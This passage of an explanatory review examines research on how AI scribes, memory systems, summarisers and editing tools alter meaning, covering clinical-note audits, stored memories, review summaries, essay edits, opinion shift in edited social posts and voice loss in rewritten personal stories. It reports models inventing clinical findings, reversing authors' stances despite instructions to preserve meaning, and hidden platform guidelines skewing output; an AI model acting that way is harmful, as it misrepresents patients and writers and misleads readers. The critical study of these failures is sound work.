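| Changed meaning | 55% | 52% |

The "changed meaning" category includes exaggeration, misread idioms and questions turned into statements. It is the closest match to "tired" becoming "resent", and both judges did barely better than chance on it. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes of meaning more than their annotators did, and they describe their own annotation as moderately harsh. If they are right, the low scores partly reflect a disagreement about how strict to be. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but a stronger model can still be more lenient than the person being summarized.

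Other results look much better. *One note in three*, an audit of AI-written clinical notes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which the best AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. The checker had the patient's record and only had to judge statements that were in the summaries. It is also easier to score well on plain agreement than on balanced accuracy. If 90% of the statements in a set were sound, a checker that approved everything would agree with the clinicians 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

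Omissions are harder to detect than unsupported claims. A checker can look up each claim in the original, but to find an omission it must first work out what the summary should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper by Fox and colleagues, is about this problem. Listing the original's points first helps, because the checker can then look for each one in the summary. Ramnath and colleagues had their judges look for skipped turns this way, one turn at a time. GPT-5 did well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't.

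### When the summary becomes the medical record

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the clinician's notes. The clinician is supposed to correct and sign each note, and later readers rely on the note rather than on anyone's memory of the conversation.

Fox and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, American clinic visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote. A language model searched the notes in twelve passes and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models then tried to refute each of these, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. At least one of these appeared in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which some clinics would provide and which might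 have prevented some of the invented names and dates. The figure was 24.8% without those errors.

Some of the errors were records of things that were discussed but never happened. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under "physical examination". In another consultation, two scribes recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly taken it back.

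The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on the standard used. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 of the proposed errors, it confirmed 9.3% under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. The share of notes in this sample with a confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. They also cite a scribe company's study in which accepting clinically reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged notes by a factor of nearly four. The choice between literal words and inferred meaning mattered more here than most differences between products could.

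Doctors who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 20 of 21 in one sample and 12 of 12 in another. But the doctor who checked the 21 also looked at nine candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and judged all nine to be errors. The strict count therefore leaves out some errors that a doctor would want corrected.

Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a company-affiliated study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, and found that the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If errors occurred independently, a 25-sentence note would have about a 31% chance of containing some invented content (1 − 0.9853²⁵).

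Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in earlier audits, but only 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. The results are closer when measured by the share of notes with an omission. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they evaluated, compared with 15.4% in the Fox audit. The physicians had been in the room, so they could notice that something was missing, but they may have overlooked things that mattered more to the patient.

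Notes can read well and still omit information. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and rated all their notes good or excellent, but found omissions in all six. The general practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* had to review and adjust nearly every summary, and several reported that essential information or risk factors were occasionally missing.

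Human note-takers make mistakes too, and few of these figures come with a human error rate for comparison. A scribe company's own study, cited by Fox and colleagues, did compare the two and found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The 11-point gap is a better measure of the AI scribe than the 31% alone.

### What happens to patients' own words

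Most audits count wrong and missing facts, so a note can pass without keeping any of the patient's words. Clinicians may welcome the change in wording. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked "could you hear any voices", and the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician called this a very good interpretation because it let them speak plainly with the patient and still have professional terms in the record.

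The researchers were more worried because the note implies that the clinician assessed the symptom explicitly. The note is also broader than the question. Auditory hallucinations include music, knocking and other sounds, and a patient who hears those could truthfully say no to a question about voices. Anyone who later reads the note would have little reason to ask again.

*AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* found that psychologists and physicians gave AI notes similar ratings overall, but psychologists rated them lower for succinctness. The researchers suggest that psychologists may care more about the social context and narrative detail that a concise note loses. The sample was small and this explanation is a guess, but it is plausible that a psychologist treating low mood may need to know how the patient described it, which a physician can do without when treating a sore knee.

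Keeping every word would make notes unusable, and professional terms help colleagues find what they need. A note can be short, use those terms, and still quote the few phrases that express the patient's own view, for instance "asked about hearing voices, said no".

### What saved memories keep and lose

Assistants' memories have the same problem on a smaller scale. Dash and colleagues used a model to rate memories from donated ChatGPT histories. It rated most of them as sound, but the ratings depended on which text the memory was compared with. The average was 4.25 out of 5 when the model was given the user's history, but 3.4 when it was given only the message that had triggered the memory. Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories overlap directly with the user's own text, but only 47% do when the comparison is limited to the triggering message. Overlap measures shared words,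 so it can't detect a lost "not" or a changed motive.

One user asked for cheap meal suggestions to have more energy during the day, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels "by adjusting his diet". The judge accepted this as a logical inference, and it probably is one, but the stored version turns a request for meals into something closer to a health plan. Dash and colleagues tested only whether what users said supported the stored memories, so their study doesn't show how much ChatGPT left out.

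Chen and colleagues measured coverage, which they call "recall", and something close to support, which they call "accuracy". They used long invented conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users. The conversations came with lists of about 15,000 points worth remembering, each labelled with its importance. GPT-4o scored what the memory systems stored.

| Memory system | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Accuracy |
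|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 85% | 60% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 65% | 61% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 65% | 61% |
| Memobase | 15% | 26% | 32% |

Three of the four systems lost more than half of the points. Chen and colleagues take the higher weighted scores as a sign that the systems prioritize important points. But the weighted scores may be higher partly because they give half credit for partly stored points, which the unweighted scores apparently don't. MemOS, the system with the best coverage, comes from a company that employs some of the researchers.

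The conversations also contained traps, in which the assistant mentioned something false about the user and the user didn't confirm it. In one, the assistant recalled the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user thanked it and mentioned Linda and Joseph, and the system stored Mark. MemOS ignored only 45% of these traps, while Memobase, which stored far less of what mattered, ignored 81%. A system that saves more of what the user said also tends to save more of what the assistant said about the user. Such a system could store the resentful reply even if the user just moved on to the next question.

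The accuracy figures are much lower than Dash and colleagues' results for ChatGPT, probably in part because Chen and colleagues designed the conversations to be difficult. When they inserted long unrelated exchanges, Mem0's coverage fell from 43% to 3%, while MemOS's rose to 82%.

A stored point can still have the wrong emphasis. Another invented user wrote that a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider their earlier dislike of the birds, but the system stored "Dislikes parrots". A word-overlap check would not have flagged the error, because the user had mentioned the dislike.

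### Summaries that changed how reviews sounded

Readers who never see the original may act on whatever the summary emphasises. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review. The underlying paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), contains two separate studies, one of how often summaries change the tone of a text and one of how those changes affect readers.

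In the study of tone, six language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 media interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

In the study of readers, the researchers had 70 people choose between products. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, they chose between two manufacturers of items such as kettles and water filters, with a positively altered summary for one and a text in the original tone for the other. Participants chose the product 83.7% of the time after reading the summary and 52.3% of the time after reading the original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The difference is about 31 percentage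 points, or a relative increase of 60%, so "32% more likely" is slightly off as a percentage-point difference and wrong as a relative increase. Participants would also pay 4.5% more for the product.

The effect is large, but Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that they had deliberately used only summaries that turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. People who think a product is better will buy it more often, and the experiment measured how much more. It doesn't show that AI summaries in general make people more likely to buy.

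Such summaries were also rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four of the models. Only about 4% of their review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. The commonest change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. ScienceBlog's statement that the models "lean positive" doesn't fit these figures. (Live Science, for its part, connects the study's 60% hallucination rate with questions about the reviews, when it comes from a separate test on news stories.)

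Even the 26% may be too high, because the labelling model makes mistakes. It matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label, and most of those would look like a change of tone. Three of the four models in the earlier version changed the label of 14.5% to 16% of reviews, which is hardly more. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label, and the true error rate may be below 8%, since some reviewers' stars don't match their words. Still, labelling mistakes could account for a good part of the measured change. It is harder for them to explain the results for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added later and which changed the label of 27.8% and 26.5% of reviews.

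One peer reviewer objected that the study had no human summaries for comparison, and that choosing what to emphasise is a normal part of summarising. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they couldn't say whether people would do better, but argued that a summary of a product review should keep its writer's judgment. That seems right, at least for the overall verdict. ScienceBlog describes a review of a Samsung tablet that began with praise, then complained about storage, connections and the battery, and ended with the reviewer returning it. The model's summary mentioned the storage problem but presented the complaints as minor drawbacks to weigh against the tablet's strengths. The review might support each claim in the summary, but the return should matter more to a buyer than everything else the reviewer said.

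Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 ways of preventing such changes, including an instruction not to alter the sentiment of the text. Some helped certain models with certain problems, but none worked for every model and problem, and reducing changes in tone sometimes made a summary rely more on the beginning of the review.

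## Measuring changes of meaning in edited drafts

Counting claims works for edits as well as for summaries, but the counts are harder to interpret for edits. A good summary adds nothing, but someone who asks for an edit wants the text to change, so a new sentence in a revised essay may be the model's invention or a useful addition. Researchers can get some idea of which it is by looking at how the author revised the same draft without a model.

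### Comparing the model's edit with the author's own

Abdulhai and colleagues made this comparison with 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received an expert's comments and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with and without the expert's comments, and asked for five kinds of edit.

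| Kind of edit | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

One student's essay starts with friends who swerved into a tree on a slippery road, weighs a few points for and against self-driving cars, and ends with the student "wary" of them and unwilling to buy one. When revising it, the student argued more firmly against the cars, saying that society should not popularise them and that they would destroy jobs. GPT-5 mini's general edit of the same draft also made the position clearer, but in favour of the technology: "I support the continued development and careful integration" of it. The edit also changed the student's refusal to buy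 such a car to a refusal to buy one "now".

The student's own revision makes the model's edit much harder to defend, because the student also wanted a clearer thesis and chose nearly the opposite one. Someone who saw only the draft and the edit could defend the edit on the grounds that the draft mentions benefits and teachers often ask for a clearer thesis.

Other changes to this essay are clearly wrong. The general edit attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment", though the student never said what state the driver was in. The minimal edit adds that the accident "has haunted me". The expansion has the student recall "how ordinary that trip felt", although the student wasn't in the car.

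The author's revision is a useful but imperfect comparison. Students may change their minds between drafts, which no assistant could be expected to guess. They also revised freely, so their revisions are the wrong standard for a grammar edit. A model asked to fix the grammar would have gone too far if it changed as much as the students did. A proofreader's corrections to the same drafts would be a fairer comparison.

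These problems matter less across many essays, because students who change their minds are unlikely to all do so in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted embeddings of the drafts and revisions and found that the students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction. Researchers disagree about how well such distances measure changes of meaning. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which models made styles more alike without changing the overall meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues read the edited essays and concluded that the common direction was towards support for self-driving cars. That fits the essay about the accident, but we can't tell from a single topic whether models move essays towards support for new technology, towards whatever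 most people approve of, or just towards an optimistic ending.

### How much of the wording changes

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured changes in vocabulary, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This compares how often each word occurs in two texts. Let P be each word's share of the original, Q its share of the edit, and M the average of the two shares. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

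where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so resentful". Each word has a share of 1/3 in its own text. "I'm" and "so" have the same share in both texts, so they contribute nothing. "Tired" has a share of 1/3 in the original and an average share of 1/6, so it contributes 1/3 × log₂ 2, or 1/3, to the first sum. "Resentful" contributes 1/3 to the second sum, and the divergence is 1/3. As here, when every replacement is new to the text, the divergence is the share of words replaced.

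The students' own revisions mostly had divergence values of about 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku's general edits, made with the expert's comments, averaged 0.476. GPT-5 mini changed the wording most. Its divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays were above 0.7.

The reported averages may be square roots of the divergence, because the paper's charts label them "mean distance", and "distance" is the usual name for the square root. If so, Claude's 0.476 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.23 and does not mean that almost half the words were replaced. The students' averages correspond to divergences between 0.04 and 0.09. The models would still have changed far more words than the students, but anyone comparing their own results with these would need to know whether their software calculates the divergence or its square root.

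Like a word-overlap check on a summary, the measure can miss a reversed meaning because it ignores word order. "I just want to stop, I don't want to be asked how I am" uses the same words as the end of the message about Mum, so the divergence is 0. An edit that replaced every word with a perfect synonym would score 1, even though the meaning stayed the same. A high value is therefore a reason to read the edit closely, but edits with low values still need to be read.

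### What a "minimal" edit did

The models' versions had 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts, even under the "minimal" instruction. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Removing first-person pronouns can change whose opinion a draft expresses. The student with the injured friends wrote "I believe" before saying that self-driving cars would help people with disabilities, and did not say how strong this argument was. GPT-5 mini's minimal edit lists the same point among "strong arguments in favor" of the cars.

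These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the instruction told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length and never asked for a minimal edit. Claude's average divergence was 0.570 under this instruction but 0.476 when the researchers just asked it to revise the essay. By one embedding measure, its "minimal" edits changed the essays slightly more than its expansions did. The result doesn't show what happens when someone asks a model to change as little as possible, but it is a useful warning to users who write "rewrite this" when they want a light polish.

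The grammar instruction is closer to what such a user would ask for, and here the expert's comments made a large difference. Adding them raised the average shift, measured by embeddings, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Comments on an essay usually concern its content, so the models received advice to fix other things along with an instruction to fix only the grammar. This conflict probably caused much of the change of meaning in the grammar edits.

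An expert probably wouldn't have advised the grammar edit in which Claude reversed a student's conclusion about the pros and cons of self-driving cars. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of an essay about an accident did less harm. That essay ended with drivers' duty to make informed decisions, and GPT-5 mini added a closing sentence about "new risks and uncertainties that give me pause". The writer might well have agreed with this sentence, but adding it was not a grammatical correction.

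The models' general edits also contained more emotional language. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a standard dictionary links to particular feelings, and found 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative words than in the drafts.

### People who let the model write

Abdulhai and colleagues studied what happens when people can choose how much a model does, rather than only asking it to edit a draft they have written. They had 100 people in the United States write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 had access to a language model and 45 did not.

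Many of the 55 people with access to the model hardly used it, so the researchers split them into heavy users, who relied on it to write much of the essay, and light users, who asked it only for information or advice or didn't use it at all. A language model then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without access.

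A relative rise like this could mean a change from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. The group sizes and the published test statistic imply shares of about 40% among people without access (roughly 18 of 45) and 70% among heavy users (roughly 18 of 26). These are estimates, but the true shares can't be very different.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but people decided for themselves whether to rely on it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to ask a model for an essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. The researchers sorted people into groups before analysing the results, which prevents them from choosing groups that fit their conclusion but doesn't make heavy users similar to everyone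 else.

A fairer test would compare all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who didn't. If the light users wrote neutral essays as often as people without access, about 30 of the 55 essays were neutral, or 55%, compared with 40% of the other group's. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100. If access made no difference, about 22 of the 55 essays should be neutral. The heavy users wrote about 18 neutral essays, so the light users would have written only about four, which would make them unusually opinionated. The light users did resemble people without access in how they rated their essays and in how varied the essays were. This is some evidence that the two groups didn't differ much to begin with, though it doesn't directly concern their opinions.

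The published conversations suggest that neutral essays came about in more than one way. One heavy user gave the model a balanced thesis, that people need money for basic needs but money alone can't bring true happiness, so the essay was balanced too. Another user asked for an "objective" opening, a "subjective" passage, a paragraph combining them, and a conclusion, but never said what they thought. The model produced the position in that essay, but nobody knows whether it replaced an opinion the user already had. The researchers could have found out by asking participants for their views before they started writing.

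Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people without access did (Cohen's d of about 1.4). But the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays, so asking users only whether they like an edit would probably not reveal the loss of voice.

### Which way edits push an opinion

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured opinion shift directly in a study published in May 2026 and later revised to cover nine models and 13 contested topics. They told the models to make Twitter posts better, more polished or more engaging, and to turn short arguments into posts, in both cases while keeping "the user's voice and meaning".

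When stance is scored from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), averaging the shift over equal numbers of supporters and opponents shows whether an edit favours one side or only adds emphasis. If an edit moves supporters from 0.7 to 0.8 and opponents from 0.3 to 0.2, both sides become more emphatic and the average shift is 0. If opponents instead move from 0.3 to 0.4, the average shift is +0.1, towards the supporters' side.

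When Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, improved posts, it shifted them in favour of feminism, abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models mostly showed similar patterns. Because the shifts favoured both Clinton and Trump, a simple political explanation doesn't fit. "Improving" a post may often mean making it more positive about whatever it mentions.

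The scores come from five classifiers, each of which compares a text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled as for or against. Together they classified 87% of the Twitter posts correctly. But the scores measure the classifiers' confidence about which side a text is on, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the writer feels. One person complained that people kept asking if they were going to be a vicar, and was "scared it might actually happen". The edit changed this to "half-convinced it's my destiny", and the score on atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061. Turning a worry into something like a calling is a serious change, but neither version gives an opinion on atheism.

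In another example, a user asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop emailing them but said they were "still voting for you". The edited post said "Can't wait to vote for you", and the score rose from 0.718 to 0.984. Here the score does reflect a change the user might mind, from loyalty despite the emails to enthusiasm.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the models' own views by having them complete a statement that began "I believe that". These views had a correlation of 0.41 with the shifts the models introduced, so they account for about 17% of the variation in those shifts (0.41²). On atheism, the models' completions were favorable, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

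The examples suggest that politeness may be the reason. Many of the posts supporting atheism mock religion, and a model that edits for politeness may remove the argument along with the mockery. One post said that Jesus "wasn't real", and the edited version said instead that his impact on history was undeniable, whether or not people believed in his divinity. Whatever the reason, a model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it will edit.

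### Edits that reversed the author's side

Tsirtsis and colleagues' main analysis excludes every edit that moved a post from one side to the other, because they reasoned that users would be unlikely to share it. Some users would surely catch such an edit, but it seems risky to assume that nearly all would, since the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues usually left the model's version of their opinion unchanged.

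The researchers report the reversals separately. The table shows how often they occurred for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. The figures for gun control, marijuana and the death penalty come from the task of turning an argument into a post.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
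|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0% | 61% | 1% | 19% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6% | 57% | 1% | 15% |
| Gun control | 0% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Legalising marijuana | 1% | 26% | 1% | 15% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 2% | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 1% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Atheism | 19% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 22% | 0% | 11% | 2% |

These rates are surprisingly high for models told to preserve the meaning, and leaving out the reversals understates the problem. Including them doesn't change the overall pattern, because they mostly go in the same direction as the smaller shifts.

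Some of the reversals are clearly real. A post with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" became one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Another user wrote that ice cracking in the summer was "SO ALARMING", with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model took the sarcasm literally and so produced a sincere warning about the climate. An editor can preserve the meaning of a sarcastic post only by working out what the writer intended.

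Other reversals may be mistakes by the classifiers, which labelled only 82% of the original posts on feminism correctly. The researchers started from posts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, but this doesn't guarantee correct labels for the edits. Random mistakes would turn supporters into opponents about as often as the reverse, so they can't explain the gap between 61% and less than 1%. A classifier that labels polite posts as supportive could explain part of the gap, since a model that removes the insults from an anti-feminist post may leave little for the classifier to recognise as opposition. Having people read a sample of the edits would show whether this happened.

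GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, so better models may reduce the problem. It still turned 19% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour, but only 1% of those in favour into posts against it. *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (Price, 2026) describes the study's first version, which covered four models and found Qwen3-8B largely neutral. In the revised version, Qwen3-8B reversed 30% of the posts against feminism and 1% of those in favour, so the earlier result is not a good reason to choose it as a neutral editor.

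The instructions given to a model also affect the direction in which it shifts meaning. When Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma that it supported conservative views, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and, with stronger wording, reversed. They found a similar effect in X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to a post. For 78 posts about abortion, Grok's context supported the author's side about 24 percentage points more often when the author was pro-life than when the author was pro-choice. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed one of X's guidelines, which encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives". Users normally never see these instructions and would have no reason to suspect that they affect the result.

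### How a small shift could spread

A shift of 0.02 in one post would hardly matter to its author, and most readers wouldn't notice it. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model to study what happens when the same edit is applied to everyone's posts. In the model, people repeatedly read each other's edited posts and adjust their opinions, while giving some weight to their original view.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, exactly neutral. The edit keeps 90% of the writer's opinion and pulls the rest towards 0.7:

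f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1(0.7) = 0.9x + 0.07.

A single edit changes the opinion expressed in a post from 0.5 to 0.52. Suppose people give a weight of 0.1 to their initial view and 0.9 to what they read. After one round, their opinion is 0.1(0.5) + 0.9(0.52), or 0.518. They write new posts from this opinion, and the assistant edits those too. Their opinion is about 0.533 after the second round and 0.544 after the third.

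It stops moving when a further round leaves it unchanged:

x = 0.1(0.5) + 0.9(0.9x + 0.07).

This simplifies to 0.19x = 0.113, so x is about 0.595. The total shift is about 0.095, nearly five times the shift from a single edit. The shift grows because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already shifted, and the assistant then shifts them again.

The result depends heavily on how much weight people give their initial view. If they gave it the same weight as what they read, the final shift would be only about 0.018, slightly less than the shift from a single edit. For this particular edit, the final shift exceeds the shift from a single edit only if people give their initial view a weight of less than about 0.47.

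The calculation assumes that everyone uses the same assistant for every post and never rejects an edit. It also assumes that readers take each edited post as the writer's real opinion, that everyone is equally stubborn, and that nobody learns anything from outside the network. It leaves out any effect of the edited text on the writer's own attitude, and that effect could make the shift larger.

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They had 60% of users adopt the assistant, let stubbornness vary, and estimated the edits from Gemma's actual behaviour. Across a range of settings, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. This maximum came from simulated users, so it doesn't predict what would happen on a real platform. The researchers suggest a large study of actual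 users. LinkedIn, which for more than two years offered a button for improving posts, would have been an obvious place for one, but it withdrew the feature in 2026.

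## Measuring changes in accounts of personal experience

An edit to a personal story can keep every event and still make the storyteller sound like someone else, or like someone who has already come to terms with what happened. Opinion shift is of little use for judging such edits, because most personal stories don't argue for or against anything.

Van Nuenen's study, published in April 2026, measures both kinds of change. It uses 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words and including Reddit posts, oral-history transcripts and written recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, once when told to improve it, once when told only to rewrite it, and once when told to revise it while preserving the author's voice. Van Nuenen compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

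### Changes in voice

The table shows seven of the markers. The figures are averages over the three models under the instruction to improve the story.

| Marker | What it measures | Change | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | Share of the text made up of the collection's 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Vocabulary range | How far a text runs before its words start to repeat | +52.7% | +1.59 |
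| Commas | Commas per 100 words | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Emotion words | Words that a standard dictionary links to feelings | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | "I", "my", "we" and so on | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | "Can't", "I'm" and so on | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Sentence length | Words per sentence | +7.1% | +0.33 |

To measure vocabulary range, a program reads through the text and, after each word, divides the number of different words by the number of words so far. When the result falls below 0.72, it records how many words that took and starts again. In "I was tired and I was sad", the result falls below 0.72 at the sixth word, because the first six words include only four different ones. People telling a story aloud repeat themselves a lot, and the models removed much of the repetition.

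The average effect size (d) across all 13 markers, ignoring direction, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. But each marker changed in the same direction with all three models. The word "improve" doesn't seem to have caused the changes, since the plain instruction to rewrite had a slightly larger average effect (1.16) than the instruction to improve (1.11).

These averages reflect vocabulary more than what most people would call voice. Seven of the 13 markers concern word choice, and their average effect is 1.43, compared with 0.54 for contractions, first-person pronouns and emotion words. Readers would probably notice "cannot" in place of "can't" sooner than a drop in common words, but van Nuenen didn't test what readers notice.

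Claude also seems to have added a good deal of text. Its versions had nine more sentences than the originals on average, and the average sentence was longer, so they must have contained more words. Van Nuenen attributes the extra sentences to splitting, but splitting alone would have made the average sentence shorter. The style markers can't show whether the extra sentences include anything the storyteller never said.

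Contractions fell sharply in the oral-history transcripts (d = −1.15) but hardly at all in the written recollections (−0.11). Van Nuenen suggests that the models move all texts towards the same level of formality, whether they start out more or less formal. GPT-5.4 doesn't quite fit this explanation, because it added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most.

### Matching a rewrite to its source

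Van Nuenen also tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style alone. The program compared each rewrite with all 300 original stories on features such as word length and the variety of letter sequences, and chose the closest. It was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Features based on whole words gave similar results.

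The low match rates don't by themselves show that the models removed nearly all trace of the authors, because the test is hard. The texts are short, and the program ignored their subject matter, which a human reader would use to match them immediately. It would help to know how often the program could match a story with its author's own second draft. If it usually failed at that too, the low rates would be due more to the test than to the models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the other two models is better evidence, because the test was the same for all three.

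In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish texts, then used other programs to infer traits such as the writers' personality and political leanings from both the originals and the rewrites. According to Nature Asia, the programs were six percentage points less accurate on the rewrites. So rewriting removes some of what a text reveals about its writer, but apparently not most of it.

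### From living through events to looking back

Van Nuenen measured narrative stance with five further markers. The table gives Cohen's d, averaged over the three models.

| Marker | What the program counts | "Improve" | "Preserve the voice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event clauses | Share of clauses with a verb of action, movement or perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person events | Phrases like "I walked" or "I saw", per sentence | −0.29 | −0.20 |
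| Looking back | Phrases like "in retrospect" or "I now realize", per sentence | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Causal connectives | "Because", "therefore", "as a result" and so on, per sentence | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns | Words like "situation" or "realization", per 100 words | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The first three markers concern the narrator's position relative to events. Rewritten stories contain fewer clauses that recount events and more phrases, like "in retrospect", that mark later comment. The other two concern how narrators explain things. In the rewrites, they give fewer reasons with "because" and more often use a noun that sums the matter up. Van Nuenen concludes that the narrator of the rewritten story is someone "who has already understood". The effects are small to medium, so this is a tendency that won't show in every rewrite.

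One of the stories shows the change clearly. The storyteller loves to keep everyone happy, including strangers, so they are worried when a stranger on a chat server changes their name to "disgusting trash". The storyteller writes, "I message them and ask them if they're okay." After a short conversation, the storyteller is delighted to have made someone's day better.

In Claude's version, the narrator says "Something inside me shifted" and describes having "always carried this deep, almost instinctive need" to see that people are all right. Claude removed both uses of "because" and changed "I message them" to "So I reached out". The happiness at the end now "settles over you softly" when you realise that a small kindness was exactly what another person needed.

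Claude rewrote this account under an instruction to preserve the author's voice. In the original, the narrator is worried, does something about it and feels happy. In Claude's version, the narrator knows what sort of person they are, what sort of happiness this was, and what it teaches about kindness. The narrator's motive also changes, from a love of keeping people happy to a need to do so.

The reasoning can remain even when the word "because" is missing. In another story, a finance executive says that because the training is hard to get through, "you really develop some unique skills". Gemini's version has no "because", but it still attributes those skills to the profession's demands, and with more confidence.

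A model can also add a reason. One storyteller described a couple breaking up by phone, "agreeing" that they had a problem they weren't mature enough to solve. GPT-5.4 wrote that they broke up "because we both knew" about the problem. The storyteller probably meant that, but the original made the connection less explicit. A program that counts connectives would record only the added "because".

Counting connectives per sentence also makes the rate depend on the number of sentences. If a story has three connectives in 12 sentences, its rate is 0.25. A rewrite that keeps all three but has 21 sentences has a rate of 0.14, although no reason has been removed. Claude added nine sentences on average, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini removed four or five, which would raise the rate. The averages in the table combine these opposite effects. Counting per 100 words, as van Nuenen did for abstract nouns, would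 have reduced the problem.

### Asking the model to preserve the voice

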